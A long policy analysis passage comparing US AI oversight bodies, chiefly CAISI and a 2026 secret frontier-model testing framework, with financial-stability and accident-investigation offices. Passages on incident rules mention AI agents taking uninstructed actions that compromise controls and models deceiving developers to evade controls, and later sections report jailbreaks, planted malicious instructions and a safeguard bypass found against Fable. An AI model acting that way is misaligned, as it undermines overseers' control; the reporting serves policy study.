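Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to use the Act to compel reports. That September the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

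These reports would have given the government regular information on training compute, which no federal office now collects, and some on security. But the test results came from the companies themselves, and the order did not require them to report how much of their research they had automated. The order's biggest weakness was that a president could revoke it, whereas only Congress can repeal the statute that gives the OFR its data powers.

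### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to lead the work and consult NIST, among others. That advisory role was smaller than the one NIST had described for CAISI a month earlier.

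Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides based on a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities, after consulting other officials. The order does not name NIST among them. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Early access is meant to let partners such as hospitals and power companies find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers have the same model. Anthropic had already done something similar in April, when it gave its Mythos model to selected partners to strengthen their defences, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes.

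The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The government could learn a good deal about vulnerable software this way, but less about the companies whose models find the flaws.

The order gives the government only a narrow range of information about developers. Its benchmark measures cyber capabilities but doesn't address, for example, biological weapons, which CAISI's own work covers. A developer may ask about a model under development, but the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release, so a model meant only for internal use could fall outside the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service sees further gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too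 short to find the risks.

Outsiders cannot tell how voluntary the framework is in practice. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The final order rules this out, as nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release. But the government has other powers over the same companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer aware of this may hesitate to decline a request for early access. Such pressure can give the government information that CAISI's agreements would not.

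### The secret framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that only participating companies would get the details.

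People briefed on the White House meetings told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art". It left out open models, which anyone can download and run. The omission is serious because a developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release but cannot recall copies of an open one. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was soon considering whether to include open models.

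Critics from different political camps objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* made a similar distinction and argued that a government review should give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If outsiders do not know the criteria or who applied them, they may suspect that the government approves models out of favouritism or objects to them as political punishment.

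Secrecy could also distort competition. A company outside the briefings has to decide whether to join without knowing what joining involves. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focused more on problems with the process itself. The NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes, and there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

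The administration argued in its defence that the tests could contain classified information and that the document was still changing. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, a White House spokesperson also said that the administration would not publicise information merely because it was unclassified. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a published test could show attackers what the government fears most or help a developer tune a model to score just below the threshold. That reasoning does not extend to the general rules for taking part, which the government could publish without revealing any test questions.

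On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and related records. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it claimed that the government was choosing which companies could release their products, without any legal authority. This overstates the order, which creates no power to block a release, and officials need little special authority to test a model that a company offers them. The group had better grounds for complaining that the government was helping to choose who got early access.

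The government's own list of records supports that complaint. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported that on 30 October the government told Protect Democracy it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that this was despite an agreement with the group in September. One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July, and another is a draft of the executive order. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so the government was already clearing companies' customers for early access five weeks before the framework was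 ready.

### Incidents, and what the states require

In October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. They defined a control incident as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies ask companies to share information about these incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). Companies must still report cyber incidents to CISA where existing law requires it.

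ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw partly on CAISI's experience running secure tests of frontier models. The request for near-misses is sensible because they are likely to be more common than disasters and can show which controls are weak. But companies can easily keep them quiet, since no outsider has been harmed.

State law is stricter in some ways. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as Biden's order. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework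 and regularly send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California is therefore entitled to information that no federal office is, although the developer writes both the assessments and the summaries.

California's definition of an incident is much narrower than the federal one. The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If agents broke into another company's computers without being told to, and nobody was hurt, this would probably be a control incident under the voluntary federal practices. The developer might have no duty to report it to California unless the agents had also deceived the developer.

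New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require large frontier developers to publish their safety protocols and to report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

CAISI has no right to see what companies send to either state. California's law lets officials share incident reports with the federal government but does not require them to, and it exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The FIO has similarly limited access to state insurance data, but it can turn to the insurers if a state does not help, whereas CAISI can only ask the developer.

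### Audits, investigations and Congress

In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that should produce much new information about safety inside AI companies. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour and hire an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board will review the audit reports, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for the committees' first compliance reviews by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither account mentions a duty to send the audits to CAISI or another federal office.

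The government can still compel companies to provide information in particular investigations. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry into several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. Congress can also issue subpoenas. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs as eager to investigate technology companies. Either route could uncover what a company knew about one incident. But investigators usually request records after they suspect something has gone wrong, and one company's records may not be comparable with another's.

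## How advice becomes action in finance and accident investigation

A non-regulatory office has influence when it leads someone else to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made. An office that persuades a regulator to adopt a bad rule still has influence.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Nobody can observe what a regulator would have done without the advice, and a count of adopted recommendations can overstate its influence. For example, the annual reports of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) are each hundreds of pages long and repeat many recommendations from earlier years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most often the council advises its member agencies to keep monitoring an issue or to continue with their current policies, which they can do without changing any decisions.

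A count can also miss influence, because much of it happens in private. In its March 2026 proposal on designations, the council expects much of its early work with regulators to be "informal and nonpublic". Outsiders would not know if an analyst's phone call led a bank examiner to ask a better question, or if a company dropped a line of business to avoid possible scrutiny.

The best evidence that an office's advice led to a change is usually circumstantial. It helps to know what the decision-maker was planning before the office gave its advice, and whether a scandal, a lawsuit or commercial pressure would explain the change equally well.

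Offices of this kind have reached decision-makers in four main ways. They supply analysis to a body that holds power, publish their findings, and help set standards that firms adopt. Some also make recommendations that a government department is legally required to answer.

### Supplying a body that holds power

Designation was the most direct route from the OFR's analysis to a binding decision, but several others handled the analysis first. Under the procedure the FSOC used in the Obama years, its staff first screened a broad group of companies with six simple financial measures. They then studied the remaining companies more closely and consulted their regulators. In the last stage, the OFR collected information from the companies themselves on the council's behalf.

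A company the council proposed to designate could contest the proposal at a hearing. The final vote needed a two-thirds majority that included the Treasury Secretary, who therefore had a veto. After designation, the Federal Reserve supervised the company and was supposed to write stricter standards for it. The company could sue within 30 days, and a court would decide whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal test for whether an agency has reasoned properly.

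The council designated four companies in this way.

| Company | Main business | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
| GE Capital | Lending | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote |
| Prudential Financial | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

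The council deliberated in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the OFR's analysis changed any of these votes. The effect of designation on the companies is easier to assess.

GE Capital offers the best evidence that designation changed how companies behaved. Before the council lifted its designation, the company sold $272 billion of its assets, cut its use of short-term funding by 86% and reorganised its corporate structure. Heavy short-term borrowing was one of the main weaknesses that regulators had failed to see before 2008. But its parent, General Electric, also had commercial reasons to shrink its lending business, so designation probably explains only part of the change.

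The evidence for the insurers is weaker. Prudential's total assets grew between its designation and its release. The council published a 66-page explanation of why the company no longer threatened the financial system, but the Congressional Research Service found that much of the evidence in it either was redacted or supported the opposite conclusion. The Federal Reserve struggled to adapt bank rules to insurers, and it never finalised the standards it proposed for them. AIG, Prudential and MetLife therefore left the system before the rules that designation was meant to impose on them had taken effect.

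#### The MetLife ruling

MetLife was the only one of the four to challenge its designation in court. In March 2016 a federal district court in Washington ruled for the company on three grounds, which a Treasury official summarised in the December 2025 minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2025). The court found that the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into serious financial trouble, adequately specified and quantified how that trouble would spread to the financial system, or considered what designation would cost MetLife.

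The council had a reasonable argument on the first point. The test in the Dodd-Frank Act is whether a company's distress "could pose a threat" to financial stability, which can be read as covering only the consequences of distress, not its likelihood. Officials are also bad at predicting which large firm will fail. The point about costs was contestable too, since the Act lists ten specific factors for the council to consider, none of which is the cost to the company, plus any other "risk-related factors" the council thinks appropriate. But supervision by the Federal Reserve is expensive, and without some estimate of likelihood the council could justify designating almost any large company by supposing that it had already collapsed.

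The ruling also made the OFR's job harder. The office can measure how much a company owes and to whom, but it is much more difficult to estimate how likely a healthy company is to fail in a future crisis and how much damage that would cause.

The government appealed, but the first Trump administration dropped the appeal in 2018. The council released Prudential that October, and no non-bank company has been under designation since. There is no public record of the council starting the process for any company since 2014.

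In 2019 Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary, presented the empty list as a success, saying that designation had encouraged the companies to reduce their risks. The Congressional Research Service leans towards a different explanation, that designation proved politically untenable. Because only four companies had been designated, they could complain that the government had singled them out. Three of them were insurers, which could argue that the council was introducing federal insurance regulation indirectly. None was a securities firm, although investment banks had been at the centre of the crisis.

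The council's separate designations of payment, clearing and settlement systems have lasted much better. It designated eight in 2012, and all eight remain on the list. These systems kept their existing regulators, and the new requirements resembled the old ones. Designation seems to have survived where it required little change and had the least influence.

#### The council's one formal recommendation

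The FSOC has used its formal procedure for recommending stricter rules only once, in 2012, when it pressed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reform money market funds, which had suffered a run after Lehman failed. The SEC later adopted reforms.

The council's non-binding advice may well have changed the outcome, which would count as influence. But the chair of the SEC had reportedly asked the council to intervene, because a majority of the other commissioners would not vote for reform. The council strengthened one side of an existing argument inside the agency, so the case does not show that it could have moved the SEC to act if the chair had been opposed.

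#### Designation policy in 2026

The test for designation has changed with each administration. In 2019 the council decided to try other remedies first and to weigh the costs and benefits of every designation. In 2023, under President Biden, it dropped both commitments as unwarranted hurdles. In March 2026 it proposed to bring them back, with some additions. Under the proposal:

1. The council would look first for risky activities across a whole market and work with existing regulators to deal with them.
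2. It would consider designating a company only if the regulators could not, or did not, deal with the risk adequately.
3. It would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat, so that the company had a way out before designation.
4. It would designate the company only if the expected benefits justified the costs, both to the company and to the economy.
5. The threat would have to be great enough to inflict "severe damage" on the broader economy, a higher threshold than the one adopted in 2023.

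The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the cost-benefit test and the assessment of a company's likelihood of distress are consistent with the MetLife ruling. The council would use that likelihood to estimate how much good a designation might do, and would not have to find that the company was likely to fail.

Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and Federal Reserve supervision would cut the chance of failure by a fifth. If the chance is 1% a year, supervision brings it down to 0.8%, and the expected benefit is 0.2% of $500 billion, or $1 billion a year. If the chance is only 0.1%, the benefit falls to $100 million a year. The case for designation can therefore depend on the chance of failure, which is the number analysts know least about. Where the council cannot calculate it, the proposal allows the council to make a judgement based on financial indicators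 and past failures.

The proposal was still a draft in July, when Treasury staff briefed the council on the public comments. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) said that work on a final version would continue. The Treasury's account of the following meeting, reprinted as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), lists no business on designations. The 2023 guidance formally applies until the council adopts a final version, but a designation seems very unlikely because the Treasury Secretary can veto one and chairs the council that wants the stricter test.

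Starting with activities could in principle work better, since it treats all the firms in a market alike. But the Congressional Research Service finds that regulators have adopted almost no activity-based rules since 2019.

#### What happens to the OFR when the council stops acting

Allen argues that the end of designations weakened the OFR as well as the council, because the council was supposed to turn much of the office's research into concrete measures. The first Trump administration made the problem worse by directing the OFR to focus mainly on supporting the council, which made the office more dependent on the council while the council was giving up its strongest power.

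Recent meetings suggest that the OFR is no longer central to the council's work. In December 2025 the official performing the director's duties attended as a guest, and nobody from the OFR was among the listed presenters. In September 2026 Treasury staff from outside the OFR presented the quarterly review of threats to financial stability, the kind of analysis that Congress created the OFR to provide. The list of members at that meeting includes the director of the Federal Insurance Office but nobody from the OFR, though this is weaker evidence because a stand-in for the OFR's director may attend as a guest.

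### Publishing findings

If an office's usual audience does not act on its advice, the office can appeal to others by publishing it. Publication can give legislators a reason to hold a hearing, investors to ask questions and a regulator to defend its record, but it also gives opponents something to attack.

The OFR learned this in September 2013, when it published *Asset Management and Financial Stability*, a study the FSOC had requested. Asset managers invest money for pension funds, companies and households. The study warned that many managers might crowd into the same investments. If prices then fell and clients rushed to withdraw their money, the managers would have to sell at the same time, pushing prices down further. The OFR acknowledged that it lacked good data on some parts of the industry, especially accounts that managers run for single clients.

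The industry objected that asset managers are not like banks. A bank that makes bad loans loses its own money and may be unable to repay its depositors. A fund's losses fall on its investors, who accepted that risk, and if the management company fails, another can take over the fund. This is a good argument against treating a manager like a bank, but it is less persuasive as an answer to the study's warning about forced sales, which can happen even if every management company stays solvent.

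The SEC, which regulates asset managers, took the unusual step of inviting public comments on the OFR's study, and many were hostile. Allen considers this dispute the best example of other agencies' resistance to the OFR. The industry saw the study as the groundwork for designating the largest managers.

The industry and the SEC reportedly stopped that effort at an early stage. In July 2014 the council told its staff to study the industry's products and activities instead of individual companies, and in December it asked for public comment on the risks. In October 2016 the SEC adopted a rule that required many funds to plan for heavy withdrawals and limited their holdings of assets that are hard to sell.

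The OFR therefore lost the argument over designation, but its warning about withdrawals reappeared in the SEC's own rule. The study may have contributed to this, since a regulator that tells a rival to stay out of its jurisdiction has to show that it can manage the problem itself. But the SEC also had other reasons to act: the council was pressing it on the subject, and a mutual fund that held risky bonds had frozen withdrawals in December 2015. The study can be credited with helping to put the question on the agenda, but not with producing the rule.

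Most of the OFR's publications have caused much less trouble. During the Obama administration, the office developed a "heat map" of weaknesses in the financial system and a daily index of stress in world markets. It intended the map to show how vulnerable the system was to a shock, and the index to complement it by showing whether a shock might be arriving. The office has not updated the heat map since 2019. Such tools may slightly inform many people, but it is difficult to name a decision they changed.

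### Setting standards that firms adopt

A shared standard can change firms' behaviour without anyone having to accept the office's view of a risk. The main example is the legal entity identifier, which the OFR helped to create and promote as a code for parties to financial transactions.

Without a common identifier, one bank may record a trading partner under its full name, another under an abbreviation and a third under the name of a subsidiary. Staff have to match the records by hand before anyone can add up what that partner owes. The OFR has said the identifier cuts the industry's costs for cleaning, combining and reporting data. Each additional user also makes the identifier more useful to the others, because they can match more of their records.

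The legal entity identifier spread partly because it was convenient and partly because regulators required it. American regulators began to require identifiers in derivatives reports in 2012, and since 2018 European rules have in effect barred firms from making many securities trades for clients without one. The OFR supplied technical work and persistence, but much of the pressure came from regulators who could refuse a report or a trade. Without those mandates, many smaller firms would probably not have paid for a code that mainly benefited regulators and big banks.

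The Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which draws partly on the OFR's repo data, is a more widely used product of the same kind of work. To calculate it, the New York Federal Reserve ranks the day's overnight Treasury repo trades by interest rate and takes the rate at the midpoint of total dollar volume. If $400 billion of trades were at 4.0%, $300 billion at 4.1% and $300 billion at 4.2%, the midpoint of the $1 trillion total would fall in the second group, and SOFR would be 4.1%. SOFR replaced LIBOR, a benchmark based on banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs, which some banks had manipulated.

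A bank that links a loan to SOFR needs a rate that both it and the borrower trust, whether or not it cares about the OFR or financial stability. The OFR's contribution is durable because banks will still need a benchmark after a change of administration.

The OFR's contribution to SOFR is also easy to exaggerate. The New York Federal Reserve began publishing the rate in April 2018, a year and a half before the OFR started regularly collecting data on cleared repos, so the rate would have existed without that collection. The OFR did help by putting some of the rate's data on a firmer legal basis. Regulators also pushed banks to stop using LIBOR, so the move to SOFR was not purely voluntary.

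Standards work best when the firms that bear the cost also benefit. A bank gains from a standard that identifies its trading partners, but it has much less reason to adopt one that would reveal its own weaknesses to competitors or regulators.

### A duty to answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. It cannot write a safety rule, ground an aircraft or fine an airline. But when it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law requires a formal written reply within 90 days, which the public can see. The reply must say whether the department intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must include a timetable for any adoption and reasons for any refusal.

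The department may refuse a recommendation, but it cannot lawfully ignore one. Ignoring it would otherwise be the easiest way for a busy agency to deal with unwelcome advice. The duty to respond also makes a poor refusal riskier for the department. Suppose investigators recommend a new cockpit warning and the department refuses because of the expense. If a second aircraft crashes for the same reason, Congress and the press can read the refusal and ask who approved it.

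The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt about 80% of its recommendations. The figure includes recommendations to companies, states and trade associations, which the 90-day duty does not cover. It suggests that the board is persuasive, but it does not directly measure influence. The board itself judges whether a response is acceptable, and it may avoid proposals it expects everyone to reject. Some recipients would have made the change anyway after a fatal accident.

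Recommendations can also take decades to be carried out. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for systems that stop a train automatically when its driver makes a mistake. Congress made such systems compulsory on many lines only in 2008, shortly after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020, half a century after the Connecticut collision. In a simple count of adopted recommendations, this would still be a success.

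#### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board is the agency most similar to the NTSB, on which Congress modelled it in 1990. It investigates industrial chemical accidents and makes recommendations, but has no power to regulate. WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) mainly ask whether a company broke a rule, while the board asks why the accident happened. It may therefore find causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers or deferred maintenance. After a toxic leak killed a worker at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, for example, its investigators blamed poor planning, poor communication between operators and deferred maintenance.

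By law, the EPA and the Labor Department, which includes OSHA, must reply to the board's recommendations within 180 days and explain any refusal. The duty to reply to the NTSB is similar but has a shorter deadline. The board has issued more than 1,000 recommendations, and companies, trade associations and state regulators have adopted many of them. Federal regulators have been harder to persuade. In 2006 the board recommended that OSHA write a general standard on combustible dust, which can explode when it builds up in factories. OSHA began work on one in 2009 and dropped it from its agenda in 2017.

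The two boards differ less in law than in resources and public attention. The Chemical Safety Board has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million, roughly a tenth of the NTSB's. The NTSB also gets more public attention because millions of air passengers want to know why an aircraft crashed, while a chemical accident mostly frightens the people who work at the plant or live near it.

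The Chemical Safety Board was still operating in 2026, but President Trump's budget for fiscal year 2027 proposed to end its funding on the ground that it duplicated the work of the EPA and OSHA. Congress had rejected his earlier attempts to close it. The board had also annoyed the administration's deregulators by warning that a planned rollback of chemical safety rules would be "a significant step backwards".

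On 26 May a tank ruptured at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The Chemical Safety Board opened an investigation within a day. A House committee was then due to consider a proposal to cut the board's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. The committee instead approved about $14 million, KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reports, though both chambers and the President still had to agree. Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’* quotes a post by a local congresswoman saying that three of the board's five seats were vacant.

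A legal duty to answer recommendations therefore does not protect the office that makes them. The EPA must still reply to a two-member board, but such a board has fewer people to investigate accidents, write recommendations and object to poor replies.

#### A weaker version for financial regulators

Similarly, under the FSOC's March 2026 proposal, the council could vote to notify a financial regulator in writing of a risk and ask for a written response within a set period. The regulator would be expected to explain what it proposed to do, what effect this would have and how long it would take.

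This would improve on advice to keep monitoring a problem, because the council would ask for a specific decision by a specific date. But the request would rest on guidance that the next council could withdraw, whereas a statute sets the 90-day deadline for replies to the NTSB. The proposal also includes no penalty for a late or empty reply and no commitment to publish the replies. The OFR could supply the evidence for such a request but could not send one itself. CAISI also has no right to a reply from developers or other agencies.

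### Was the OFR too timid?

In January 2014 the economist Simon Johnson called the OFR disappointing. According to Allen, Johnson argued that the country needed a bold new view of risks to the financial system and that the office was largely preserving the status quo. Johnson joined the OFR's advisory committee that July and stayed until 2017, so he evidently thought the office could improve.

The writer Nassim Taleb had made a more fundamental objection in 2011. Financial crises usually come from rare, extreme events, and he argued that the OFR's models could not measure these any better than the industry's own, and that regulators who trusted the results would become overconfident. If he was right, giving the OFR more influence could be dangerous, because its errors would spread to every agency that relied on it.

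Allen answers the charge of timidity by arguing that any research agency with little authority will seem unambitious. A research office produces papers and data, whose effects are less tangible than an enforcement agency's fines and court victories. This argument has considerable merit. The OFR's work on identifiers saved effort in thousands of firms, but it never made headlines as a billion-dollar penalty would.

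However, this reply would excuse a lazy research office as easily as a diligent one, since neither has fines to show. It also fits some of the OFR's record better than the rest. Johnson wrote only four months after the asset management study, which was hardly timid, since it took on a powerful industry and offended its regulator. The reaction gave the OFR a strong reason to choose safer subjects. Neal Wolin, the Deputy Treasury Secretary, had reportedly advised Berner against "setting unrealistic goals", so some of the caution may have come from the Treasury's leadership. Allen concedes that the OFR's lack of ambition disappointed its founders, and she believes it could have done more with support from the FSOC and other regulators.

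## What influence the US AI testing centre has had

CAISI has changed few decisions that outsiders can identify. Developers have fixed flaws that it found. But when the government first restricted the release of a frontier model, in June 2026, it seems to have acted mainly on a private company's warning.

### Repairs that followed CAISI's tests

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but published only some of them, so outsiders cannot see most of its effects on developers. The best-documented fix was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a customer's behalf. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in it. An attacker could have used them to take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day.

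Anthropic gave a less specific account the same month. It had let government researchers test its systems at several stages of development and changed its defences because of what they found, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers came from both CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the changes.

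Both accounts come from companies that benefit from appearing cooperative, but a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. A quick repair also requires little sacrifice from a developer, so neither case shows that CAISI could persuade a company to postpone a profitable release.

### What CAISI published

In its published evaluations, CAISI usually gives a model and several rivals the same tasks and compares their scores. In December 2024, for example, CAISI and UK AISI reported on o1, then OpenAI's newest model. In CAISI's tests, o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 public hacking exercises, while the best of the other models solved 35%.

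In September 2025, CAISI published a report comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI published an evaluation of another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026.

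Senator Budd's office (2026) credits this work with helping American researchers and businesses to avoid unsafe Chinese models. That is plausible, but there are no public figures on how many businesses changed their plans. The reports were also easy for CAISI to publish. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download its models, and the results pleased an administration that wanted to show America was ahead. We cannot infer from these reports whether CAISI could have published an equally harsh one on an American developer.

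### How the government restricted Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break these safeguards before the launch. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

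Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that his researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites sources who said that he raised the matter during a call about something else, and that White House officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. In *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions instead said that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. According to Axios, at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

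On Friday 12 June Bessent met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Officials then held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and urged him to withdraw the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the department's export control bureau, joined some of the calls. Cai and Haslett name eight officials who took part in the day's discussions, and Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, is not among them. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof". This account of the day rests almost entirely on unnamed officials.

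The result is better documented. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Quartz (2026) reported that President Trump had personally authorised the restriction.

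### How much CAISI's findings counted

The best evidence that CAISI mattered is Kessler's testimony to a House committee in July, which S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and denied that it was "based on a phone call". When a committee member pressed him on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said the job belonged to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

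Kessler's testimony was on the record, so it deserves more weight than a remark from an unnamed official. But he had taken part in the decision and was defending it against the charge that it was improvised. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed it, because this type of letter does not require their approval. In S&P Global's account, he named the office that assesses models but did not describe anything it had found.

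Transformer, relying partly on unnamed sources, concluded that CAISI was only peripherally involved and that its evaluations had little effect on the outcome. CAISI staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, but the date is not public.

These accounts are compatible, because CAISI may well have produced an assessment that officials had, or at least knew about, when they decided for other reasons. The timing supports this reading. If Axios' source is right, the government knew about the release in advance and allowed it, then demanded a withdrawal within about a day of Jassy's warning. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, also attributed the decision to an outside report. According to Tom's Hardware, he said publicly that a trusted partner had disclosed a jailbreak and that Amodei had declined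 to fix it or withdraw the model.

The NSA may have mattered more than either CAISI or Amazon. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Amazon's warning may therefore have given the NSA an opportunity to obtain export controls it already wanted.

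### CAISI's part in restoring access

CAISI's role in ending the restriction is clearer. Transformer reports that Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also described him as running technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit in France. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier against the technique described in Amazon's report. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

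Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's tests probably gave officials technical grounds for changing their minds. Still, Anthropic was fixing a problem that Amazon had found, and Bessent and Wiles were by then pressing the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access.

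"Extraordinarily strong" is Anthropic's description of CAISI's view. If it is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the restriction. CAISI may have formed this view only after 12 June, or officials may have known of it earlier and discounted it.

A testing office is well placed to settle technical disputes like this one. Anthropic argued that Amazon's technique gave an attacker nothing new. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same software vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one demonstration attack that Fable had produced. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

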